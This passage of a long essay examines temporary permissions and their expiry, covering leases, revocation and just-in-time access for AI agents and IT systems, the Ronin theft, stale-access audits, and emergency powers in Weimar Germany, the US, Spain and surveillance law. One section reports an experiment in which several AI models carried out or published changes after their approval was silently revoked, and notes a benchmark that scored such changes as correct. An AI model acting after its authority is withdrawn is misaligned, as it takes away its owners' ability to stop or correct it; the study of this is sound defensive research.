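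The budget also limits how long an agent holds extra permissions, but not how much damage it can do in that time. An agent can copy a password file in seconds, for example. The issuer can count only the permissions it has a record of, so none of the limits would cover a forgotten password stored in one of the agent's tools.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is simpler, with no prices, budget or leases. It checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules, which a language model updates as the task goes on. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but widens them only with approval. Progent has the advantage of being working software that developers can add to existing agents with a few lines of code. In a fast-moving emergency, however, an agent might need one approval after another, and tired approvers tend to say yes. Under the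 elastic scheme, the owner would set the limits in advance and be interrupted only when a request exceeded the budget.

### Emergencies that nobody foresaw

The main objection to narrow grants is that nobody can know in advance which permission an emergency will require. A company may prepare a grant for restarting servers and then face an attack that it can stop only by cutting off a supplier's network.

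Macaroons partly solve this, because people can narrow a permission when they hand it over. The engineer only had to predict that someone might need to restart a server, not incident 481 itself. Past incidents also help predict which permissions people will need, just as override logs in Norwegian hospitals showed which permissions staff regularly lacked. The elastic proposal uses a similar review to suggest adding frequently leased permissions to an agent's baseline and removing unused ones. Removing unused emergency permissions would be a mistake unless they stayed in the envelope.

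Prepared grants won't fit every emergency. Suppose a company has 500 servers, and its prepared grants, which cover one server each, are enough in 90% of emergencies. The other 10% require access to all 500. Average exposure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 500, or about 51 servers per emergency, roughly a tenth of the exposure if every responder got full access. If approving the wider access takes ten minutes, the average delay across all emergencies is one minute.

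That average understates the risk, because the attacks that nobody prepared for are likely to include the most serious ones, and a ten-minute delay could decide the outcome. A company that relies on narrow grants therefore also needs a quick way to widen them, with an approver who is awake and has practised the procedure.

Listing what a responder should never do alone is easier than predicting everything it might need to do. A broad emergency grant can still exclude deleting backups, altering logs and changing anyone's permissions. Occasionally one of these actions will be the right response, for instance if the attacker has infected the backups. A person would then have to authorise it separately, and the delay is easier to justify when the action may be irreversible.

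## Grants that end by themselves, and grants that do not

Even a narrow grant becomes a standing privilege if it never ends. Someone can *revoke* a grant by withdrawing the permission, or the grant can be a lease, which ends at a set time unless someone renews it. One of the largest cryptocurrency thefts on record relied on a temporary permission that had no end date and that nobody revoked.

### The Ronin theft

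Sky Mavis built Ronin, a cryptocurrency network, for players of its game Axie Infinity. A "bridge" held the money that players had moved there from Ethereum, a much larger network. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine *validators*, computers that check transactions. Sky Mavis ran four of them, and a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, ran another.

Sky Mavis' *Back to Building* (2022), the company's own account of the theft, gives this sequence:

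1. In November 2021 the network had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO to help it distribute free transactions. The DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf.
2. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission.
3. Attackers later deceived a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and took control of its four validators.
4. One of the company's servers could still obtain the DAO's signature, which gave the attackers their fifth.
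5. On 23 March 2022 they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar, in two transactions.

Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when the stolen money was worth more than $600 million. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

The five-of-nine rule should have forced a thief to break into at least two organisations. While the old permission lasted, breaking into Sky Mavis was enough. The company soon raised the number of validators to 11 and set a long-term goal of more than 100. That makes signatures harder to collect, but any new validator could also let someone else sign for it and forget to revoke the permission. Sky Mavis's announced fixes did not include expiry dates for such permissions. A 30-day lease last renewed in December would have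 run out by the end of January, seven weeks before the theft. The attackers would then have needed another way to get a fifth signature.

### When the network or the revoking service fails

Revoking a permission works only if the revocation message arrives. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, addressed this problem for shared files. A workstation keeps a copy of a file to avoid fetching it repeatedly, and must stop using the copy when someone changes the original. In the Andrew file system, the server notified each workstation of the change. If the notice got lost, the workstation could keep using the old copy until its next routine check, which might be ten minutes away.

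With a lease, the server guarantees that for a fixed time, for example ten seconds, nobody will change the file without the workstation's approval. If the server can't reach the workstation, it waits ten seconds and then makes the change. By then the workstation has stopped relying on its copy, even though the two machines haven't communicated.

The same difference applies to emergency permissions:

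| What goes wrong | Grant that lasts until revoked | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| A revocation message gets lost | The holder keeps the permission until someone notices | The holder keeps it until the lease ends |
| The service that manages grants is down | Nobody can end the grant | Nobody can extend the grant |
| Everyone forgets about the grant | It continues indefinitely | It ends on time |
| The emergency lasts longer than expected | The holder can keep working | The holder loses access unless someone renews it |

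A lease ends access when renewals stop, which is the safer outcome if the main danger is misuse. For a defender in the middle of an attack, losing access may be the greater danger, and an attacker can cause it by cutting the connection that carries renewals. An attacker who had hijacked the defender would cut the same connection to block a revocation, but the access would still end when the lease expired.

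Leases also depend on clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that a holder with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. A defender AI with an administrator's permissions might be able to change its own clock, so the systems that carry out its commands should time the lease.

Another approach is to check with the revoking service before every use. Web browsers tried this with certificates, the digital documents that show which key belongs to a website. The browser asked the issuer whether it had revoked the certificate, but issuers' servers were unreliable, so browsers connected anyway when they got no answer. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* calls this pointless during an active attack, because someone who can intercept the connection can also block the answer. Refusing to connect without an answer would have been safer, but Helme recalls in *Let's Encrypt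 to end OCSP support in 2025* that this was unpopular because it made a website's availability depend on a server its owner didn't control. Let's Encrypt, a certificate issuer, scheduled its own checking service to shut down in August 2025 and publishes lists of revoked certificates instead.

### How long a lease should last

Suppose emergencies last two hours on average, and an emergency in progress is equally likely to end in any given minute. The chance that one outlasts a grant of *T* hours is then e^(−*T*/2).

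| Length of grant | Emergencies that outlast it | Average time left on the grant when the emergency ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 61% | 13 minutes |
| 4 hours | 14% | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| 8 hours | 2% | 6 hours 2 minutes |

(The last column counts emergencies that outlast the grant as zero.)

Renewal improves this trade-off. With one-hour leases that the responder can renew, an emergency on average needs about 1.5 renewals and leaves 32 minutes of unneeded access. If 5% of renewals fail because nobody answers, about 7% of emergencies are cut short. A four-hour grant without renewal cuts short twice as many and leaves much more unneeded access.

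Machines can renew leases far more often than people can. For the files that Gray and Cheriton studied, ten-second leases cut checking traffic to about a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked before every use, and longer leases saved little more. A human approver who had to renew a grant every ten seconds would soon stop reading the requests. But if the holder's software renews the lease automatically, the lease may never end. Gray and Cheriton note that an idle workstation set to renew in advance keeps leases on files it is no longer using. Renewal should therefore depend on evidence that the emergency is continuing, from a source the holder doesn't control.

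### Just-in-time elevation in Google Cloud

Cloud companies sell leases on permissions as *just-in-time elevation*, in which staff get extra permissions for a task and then lose them automatically. Google's version works as follows, according to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* and its instructions for administrators, Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*:

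1. An administrator creates an *entitlement*, which lists the permissions on offer and who may request them. It sets a maximum duration, between 30 minutes and seven days, and says whether a request needs a reason or an approver.
2. An engineer requests a grant for a chosen length of time and gives a reason if the entitlement requires one.
3. If the grant needs approval, the approvers have 24 hours to respond before the request lapses. For emergencies, the administrator can let selected responders skip this step.
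4. The service adds the engineer to the access list of the relevant resource, with a condition that limits the permission to the approved period.
5. At the end of that period, the service removes the entry. The engineer can also give up the permission early, and an administrator can revoke it.

The service keeps logs of who had access to what, when and why. AI agents can request grants in the same way, and administrators can allow agents to approve them. A company could therefore have one agent approve another's emergency access, which risks both agents making the same error.

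A permission may keep working for several minutes after it is revoked. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that a change to an access list typically takes two minutes to spread through the system, and can take seven minutes or longer. A program that sends ten commands a second could send 1,200 in two minutes.

Some organisations instead add responders to a group that has emergency permissions and remove them afterwards. Someone has to remember to remove them, and the removal can take hours to spread, generally longer than an addition. The system that spreads these changes can also fail. In June 2022 Google reported worldwide delays to permission changes and listed no workaround, according to the copy of its notice in IsDown's *Outage in Google Cloud* (2022).

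Engineers can also lose access during an incident when a grant expires. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* explains that nobody can start a second grant of the same scope before the first one ends. A new grant also needs time to take effect, so access may lapse for a few minutes even if approval is immediate. A cautious engineer will ask for more time than the job seems to need and give up the permission early, which again relies on remembering to do so.

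### How long access outlives its purpose

Good measurements of forgotten emergency grants are scarce, but auditors have often studied a similar problem, accounts that stay active after people leave their jobs. In both cases, someone has to remove the access when it is no longer needed.

*USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, examined USCIS, the agency that handles immigration applications. In a sample of 297 people who had left the agency, 98 (33%) still had network access more than 24 hours later, and 48 of them had it for at least 22 days. In 83 of the 98 cases, the service desk had received late, incorrect or no notice of the departure. The service desk generally closed accounts on time when it was properly informed.

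The agency relied on a backstop that disabled any account unused for 30 days. This resembles a lease that each login renews. The rule disables forgotten accounts, but not an account that a former employee or a thief keeps using.

Audits of other DHS agencies found similar problems:

- At the immigration enforcement agency ICE, 84% of the accounts examined stayed active after the person's last workday, according to HSToday's *OIG Finds Weaknesses in ICE's IT and Network Access Controls*.
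- The figure was 75% at the disaster agency FEMA, in DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023).
- At Customs and Border Protection, 20% of sampled employee accounts stayed open too long. Of employees who had moved to new positions within the agency, 17% kept access they no longer needed, as Jamison (2026), in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control*, reports.

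The audits used different deadlines, so these percentages don't show which agency was worst. They also count open accounts, not misuse.

Physical passes can also stay active after they are no longer needed. The Intercept (2022) reported that DHS had failed to deactivate nearly half of departing staff's identity cards within the required 18 hours, and that more than 36,000 may never have been deactivated. The department's records were too incomplete to establish the true number.

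Website certificates provide better evidence on what expiry dates achieve. When a site changes its hosting company, the old host may keep a valid key and could use it to impersonate the site. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, studied this and other ways outsiders keep valid keys, and found that they affected more than 15,000 new domains a day. They estimated that cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 90 would reduce such access by 75%, almost in proportion to the 77% cut in lifetime. The old host's access ends when the certificate expires, even if no one notices that the site has moved. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had exploited the keys.

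Google and GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys, studied private keys that people had accidentally published online. According to daily.dev's *2,622 Valid Certificates Exposed*, 2,622 certificates tied to these keys were still valid in September 2025. The researchers emailed about 600 organisations, and only 9% responded. They then contacted the certificate issuers, and by January 2026 the number of valid certificates had fallen to 84. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the problem, but contacting the issuers, who have the power to revoke certificates, worked far better than asking the holders to act.

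The unused cloud permissions described in the previous section are weaker evidence, since those counts don't show when anyone last needed the permission.

### Approvals that go out of date

An expiry date or a revocation is useful only if the system checks the permission when the action happens. AI agents often check earlier. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an approval, prepares a software release and then sends it. If the owner withdraws the approval after the agent reads it but before the agent sends the release, the receiving service may confirm that the files haven't changed and publish them anyway.

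Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approvals in three AI products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors had fixed all the flaws. In five cases, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command in a different directory. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concerned OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in other products.

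The proposed remedy is *commit-time authorization*. The service that carries out an action checks the authority for it at the moment the effect becomes final, in a single step that no other change can interrupt. It looks for a justification that meets five conditions:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts behind it still hold, such as the version of a file.
- Any earlier steps it depends on are complete.
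- The request matches the approved action exactly, including its target and contents.
- Nobody has cancelled the line of work it belongs to.

A single approval must satisfy all five conditions. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a customer's file, and the file then moves on to version 8. A second manager approves the change to version 8 but later withdraws that approval. No live approval now covers a change to version 8, but a check that tests each condition separately could still let the change through, because the first approval is live and the second names the current version.

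If the approval and the action are on separate services, a single step can't cover both, so the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, with an expiry time. This is a small lease. If someone revokes the approval after the reservation is issued, the action can still go ahead until the reservation expires. Very short reservations reduce that risk but block legitimate work. In one test, a program running sixteen tasks at once typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost none of its actions succeeded under a 100-millisecond limit. A faster arrangement completed more than 99% of actions within 300 milliseconds.

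### What agents did after a revocation

Santos-Grueiro also tested how five models behave when their authority changes during a task. The instructions allowed an agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent started work, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority.

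| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's cybersecurity filter refused some of the requests.

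The first column counts more than disobedience, because in 22 of the 36 cases nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have found out by looking again, but GPT still went ahead without authority in eight and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12. Notices worked much better, although they sometimes came too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with notices, it had sent its own change along with its preparations, before the notice could arrive.

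A service that checked authority at the final step allowed no unauthorized changes, but this was guaranteed because the experiment's scoring applied the same rule as the service. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In a separate test, agents had to fix a bug and publish the fix, but someone silently revoked their approval before they published. Without a check on the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests. With the check, the service refused every attempt to publish there. In 11 of the 12 runs, the agent then published to a separate test system for which it had approval, as its instructions suggested. In the other run, it stopped.

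Ordinary performance measures can miss such violations. On three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark, the official scoring gave full marks for changes that agents had made after losing permission, because it was based only on the final state of the database.

These were all small tests on artificial tasks or old bugs, so the rates may differ in real use. The protection also depends on listing every relevant condition and sending every action through a service that checks those conditions.

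## Emergency powers in law and how long they last

A computer can enforce the end date of a temporary permission, but people have to enforce the end date of a government's emergency powers, and by then the government may command the police and the army.

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman republic could advise one of the two consuls, who normally ran the state, to appoint a dictator. The dictator had a specific task, such as fighting a war, and had to give up the office after six months at most. The people who declared the emergency therefore normally handed the power to someone else. Dictators generally kept to the time limit for about three centuries, but it could not stop a general whose army had already taken the city. Sulla became dictator with no end date in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

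### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Germany's constitution of 1919 had no such time limit. Under Article 48, the president could take whatever measures were necessary when public safety and order were in serious danger. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and protection from house searches. The chancellor, who led the government, had to countersign each decree, but the president appointed the chancellor. The president had to inform the Reichstag, the lower house of parliament, of each measure and revoke it if the Reichstag demanded.

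Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution worked like a break-glass override with parliament as the reviewer. A presidential decree stayed in force without majority approval until someone withdrew it, and the Reichstag needed a majority to end it.

Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article 136 times between 1919 and 1925. He used it against armed uprisings, but also for economic measures during the inflation of 1923, which stretched the meaning of "public safety and order". Parliament mostly accepted this.

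The Reichstag's power to annul decrees failed in July 1930:

1. The Reichstag rejected a finance bill from the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, who had no majority.
2. President Paul von Hindenburg put the measures into force by decree.
3. On 18 July the Reichstag voted narrowly to annul the decree.
4. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, which another article of the constitution allowed him to do.
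5. A week later he issued a revised version of the decree, when there was no Reichstag sitting that could annul it.

The constitution allowed 60 days for an election and another 30 before the new Reichstag had to meet, so the president could get up to three months without review. In the September election, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, the largest party, feared that another election would help the Nazis further, so they stopped supporting motions to annul Brüning's decrees. Lawmaking then moved from parliament to the president. Historians' counts differ slightly, but these are the usual figures:

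| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 41 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 |

In July 1932 the next chancellor, Franz von Papen, used Article 48 to take over the government of Prussia, the largest German state. That September the Reichstag voted against Papen by 512 to 42. Papen had already put on the presiding officer's desk an order dissolving the Reichstag, and the government treated the vote as void.

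Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 28 February, the day after a fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber, Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under Article 48. It suspended personal liberty, freedom of the press, freedom of assembly and other rights "until further notice". The decree remained in force until the Nazi state fell in 1945.

The government used the decree to arrest Communist members of the Reichstag, who would otherwise have voted against the Enabling Act. The remaining members passed the act in March, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The act did have an expiry date, 1 April 1937, but a Reichstag that by then contained only Hitler's supporters extended it twice, and Hitler extended it by his own decree in 1943.

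### Did Article 48 destroy the republic?

Historians have argued about this since the 1950s. Karl Dietrich Bracher held that rule by decree let politicians avoid the compromises that parliamentary government needs, and that Brüning's government was the first stage of the republic's collapse. Werner Conze replied that the parties had already lost the ability to govern, and that Brüning used the only means left. Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, thought the effect of Article 48 depended on who used it. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he credited it with helping to save the republic in 1923.

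Election results support parts of both arguments. The Nazis and Communists together held 66 of 491 seats in the Reichstag that Hindenburg dissolved in 1930, and 184 of 577 in the next one. The dissolution therefore made a democratic majority much harder to find, which supports Bracher's argument. It also suspended the body that could revoke the president's emergency decrees. But by July 1932 the two parties held more than half the seats, and no change to Article 48 could then have produced a stable democratic government. Hindenburg also used his ordinary power of appointment, not Article 48, to make Hitler chancellor. Article 48 didn't cause the depression or the Nazi vote, but it removed much of the pressure on the parties to agree while agreement was still possible.

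### The National Emergencies Act

American emergencies once had no end date either. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one that President Truman had declared, as Little recounts for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, the act had three main safeguards:

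- An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it.
- Congress could end it at any time by a vote of both houses, which the president could not veto.
- Congress would consider every six months whether to end it.

A president's emergency powers come from laws other than the act itself. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) counts nearly 100 provisions that require only a declaration of emergency.

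The second safeguard lasted seven years, until the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, that Congress could not make decisions with legal force without presenting them to the president. Congress then changed the act so that ending an emergency takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 senators.

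Congress also neglected the six-monthly review, and neither house voted on ending an emergency until 2019. That year both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, which he was using to pay for a wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 votes to override fell 38 short. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end certain tariff emergencies, which suspended the deadline that would have forced a vote.

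The Senate passed a resolution to end a separate emergency, declared to impose tariffs on Brazil. The last recorded step was that the House received the resolution, according to congress.wiki's *Terminating the national emergency declared to impose duties* (2025).

### Forty-eight emergencies

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. About 48 were still in force, and 24 of those were at least ten years old. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks, the 25th year in a row that it had been renewed (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

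These ages are less alarming than they look, because all but two of the 24 oldest emergencies rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents mainly use for sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals. To keep sanctions on North Korea, a president has to keep declaring that North Korea is an emergency. Congress could have put long-lasting sanctions into ordinary law, much as a Norwegian hospital could have moved routine overrides into its ordinary permissions.

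Automatic expiry has sometimes worked. The swine flu emergency of 2009 appears in the list with no renewal and no formal end, so it presumably expired. But a president who lets an emergency lapse can declare another. When an emergency over Russian uranium expired, a new one already protected the same property. Trump declared an emergency over the electricity grid in 2020 that nobody appears to have renewed. He declared another grid emergency on 26 August 2026 in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

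New declarations have also become more frequent. From 1981 to January 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump declared 12 in the first 19 months of his second term.

Diamond argues that many of these are not real emergencies. The best example is the "national energy emergency" of January 2025, which Trump declared by claiming a shortage of energy while his administration was blocking wind power. He renewed it a year later without further explanation. Diamond works for an organisation that specialises in environmental law, and his count of emergency orders is rough because it includes any order containing the word "emergency". The contradiction in the energy policy is stronger evidence for his argument than the count.

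### The tariff ruling

Courts rarely decide whether an emergency is real, which they tend to treat as a political question, but they are more willing to decide what an emergency allows. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Supreme Court held by six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, that the law does not authorise tariffs. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

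The ruling limited the powers Trump had under the emergency, but not how long he could keep them. On 24 March, a month after losing the case, he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. He could no longer use it for those tariffs, but it still gave him IEEPA's other powers.

Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that courts should read such laws narrowly because the president receives the power and can also veto any attempt to take it back. Amar (2026) supports this argument in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*.

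### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) compared years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if the risk in an ordinary year were 4%, it would rise to 7% in an emergency year, and most emergency years would still pass without a decline.

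The cause of the decline is hard to identify because governments declare emergencies during wars, uprisings and economic crises, which can all damage democracy even without a declaration. Leaders who already plan to weaken their opponents may also be quicker to declare an emergency.

An invented example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis year, and democracy declines in 9% of crisis years and 3% of calm years, whether or not the government declares an emergency. Governments declare emergencies in half of crisis years and 5% of calm years. Just over half of emergency years are then crisis years, and democracy declines in about 6.2% of emergency years, compared with 3.3% of other years. Emergencies would appear to raise the risk by 85% even though they had no effect.

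Researchers can compare countries with similar crises, but they can't measure everything that led one leader to declare an emergency and another not to. The 75% figure is good evidence that emergencies are a warning sign, but weaker evidence that a country could avoid the decline by not declaring one.

Natural disasters reduce one difficulty in studying emergency powers, because governments don't choose when they strike. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, 2022) compares these provisions by how much they favour the executive and how easily the executive can invoke them. It finds that more people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, and that this effect was stronger where emergencies were easier to declare.

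Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect this result. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries choose their constitutions, and a country with a history of bad government may both adopt strong emergency powers and have poorly built houses. The finding therefore doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths, but it does challenge the assumption that a stronger executive saves more lives.

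### Pandemic emergencies that ended

COVID-19 hit nearly every country within a few months, so researchers could compare how governments responded to the same kind of threat. In *The Bound Executive* (2021), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed more than 100 countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often restrained national leaders. This counts against the theory that nobody can check the executive in a crisis. They did the survey during the pandemic, so they could not establish how many emergency powers would outlast it.

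Spain's government can declare a "state of alarm" for 15 days, after which the lower house of parliament must approve any extension. In 2020 the government had to bargain for votes every two weeks, and its support shrank. The house approved the first extension in March by 321 votes to 0, and the sixth in June by 177 to 155. The government let the alarm end on 21 June.

That October, parliament approved a single six-month extension of a new state of alarm. A year later, five months after the alarm had ended, the Constitutional Court ruled the extension unconstitutional, partly because parliament had given up its regular control over the government.

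Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree in March 2020 without setting an end date. That emergency ended in June, but others followed, and in 2022 the government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine. The governing party held two-thirds of the seats throughout, so needing parliament's consent was little different from needing the government's own. In the United States, Congress passed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, and President Biden signed it. That emergency is the only one of the 91 on the Brennan Center's list recorded as ended by Congress.

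### Who has to act for the power to continue

Both Spain and the United States put end dates on emergencies, but the American president can renew one by publishing a notice, while the Spanish government needs legislators' votes. An expiry date limits the holder of a power only if someone else must approve the renewal. If the holder can renew it alone, the date is only a prompt to do so. When a power lasts until others act to stop it, a legislature can easily let it continue by doing nothing.

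| Rule | What it takes to continue | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 48 | Nothing, unless the Reichstag votes to annul | The decree continues |
| National Emergencies Act | A yearly notice from the president | The emergency ends |
| Spain's state of alarm | A vote of the lower house | The alarm ends |
| Ackerman's proposal | A larger majority each time | The emergency ends |

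Reformers in the United States want to put the burden of winning votes in Congress on the president. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would end each emergency after 20 working days of each house unless Congress approved it. A president would then need majorities in both houses, instead of a third of one, to keep an emergency going. In November 2026 the legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The president would probably veto any such law because it would limit the president's own power.

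In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting the executive act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve about two months of emergency powers. Each further two months would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80% for every renewal after that. South Africa's constitution already had a milder version, with a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

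Under Ackerman's rising majority rule, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end an emergency once it had lasted about half a year, whereas under the National Emergencies Act, 34 senators can keep one going. Ackerman's rule also gives the government a reason to consult its opponents early, since it will need their votes later.

One objection is that some emergencies are long. In a three-year war, a fifth of the legislature could demand concessions in return for powers that the country needs. The rule may also be too weak when people are most afraid. France's National Assembly exceeded Ackerman's 80% threshold when it extended a state of emergency by 551 votes to 6 after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and again when it extended it by 489 to 26 after an attack in Nice the following July.

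The French emergency ended in November 2017, after almost two years, but only after parliament had put versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Those provisions were also due to expire, but parliament made them permanent in 2021. No renewal rule prevents this, because a legislature that can approve an emergency power can also make it permanent.

### Sunset clauses in surveillance law

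A *sunset clause* sets an expiry date for all or part of a law. When Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks, it set sixteen of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress later made fourteen of them permanent and extended the other two, so none of the sixteen expired under that first sunset.

Later sunsets did more. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was using one of the two remaining provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then replaced it with a version that ended the bulk collection. The provision lapsed again in March 2020 and Congress did not renew it, although the government could still use it for investigations that had already begun. A sunset works better when the public has learned something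 new about the power since the last vote.

The most recent test is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 2008 provision that lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This includes their messages with Americans, and officials can search the collected data for Americans' information without a warrant. Supporters point out that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. It is not formally an emergency power, but it expires unless Congress renews it, and the agencies that use it cannot renew it themselves.

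In April 2026 the House rejected renewals of five years and 18 months. Congress instead extended the law until 30 April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). It then extended the law for another 45 days. A compromise seemed possible until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting head of national intelligence. Even Democrats who had supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was in line to oversee it. The law expired at the end of 12 June.

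Collection continued after the law lapsed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme a year at a time, and an approval stays valid for its full term even if the law behind it lapses, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Companies still had to hand over messages or risk fines of $250,000 a day. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the existing orders run until 17 March 2027, so the power will last nine months past its expiry date.

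This delay lets legislators refuse a bad renewal without cutting off intelligence overnight. It also makes the law's expiration date misleading, so anyone who wants to know when a power ends has to check every order issued under it as well as the law.

The lapse did give reformers leverage. They want officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans' information, and the Congress that takes office in January 2027 is more likely to require one. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, has therefore urged colleagues to renew the law before then, warning that a later version would be "a very different 702". *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members who oppose the surveillance would then have to vote against the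 whole defence bill to stop the renewal.

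## What cannot be taken back when a grant ends

Ending a grant stops the holder from using its permissions again, but it doesn't take back anything the holder gained by using them. A contractor who copied a customer list still has it after the company cancels the contractor's login. An engineer who used a one-hour grant to create a second account can log in with that account the next day.

Some actions are much easier to reverse than others. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents whose instructions change partway through a task, sorts actions into four classes:

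- actions that change nothing, so there is nothing to undo;
- actions with an exact opposite, such as renaming a file;
- actions that someone can only compensate for, at a cost, such as charging the wrong customer;
- actions that nothing can make good.

Better tools can make an AI model's future actions easier to undo, for example by postponing irreversible steps, but a better model can't make an action easier to undo after taking it.

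By these definitions, reading a secret file leaves nothing to undo, because it changes nothing. That makes sense for correcting a task but not for security, since the reader still knows the secret. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method that returns an agent's files to an earlier state after a mistake but lets the agent keep the lessons it learned. The method can't retract an email the agent has sent. Keeping what it learned helps an agent solve a puzzle, but it would be dangerous if the agent had read a password.

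### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is an early description of this difficulty. When a customer runs someone else's program on private data, access rules can limit the program to the data it needs, but the program may still pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the *confinement problem*.

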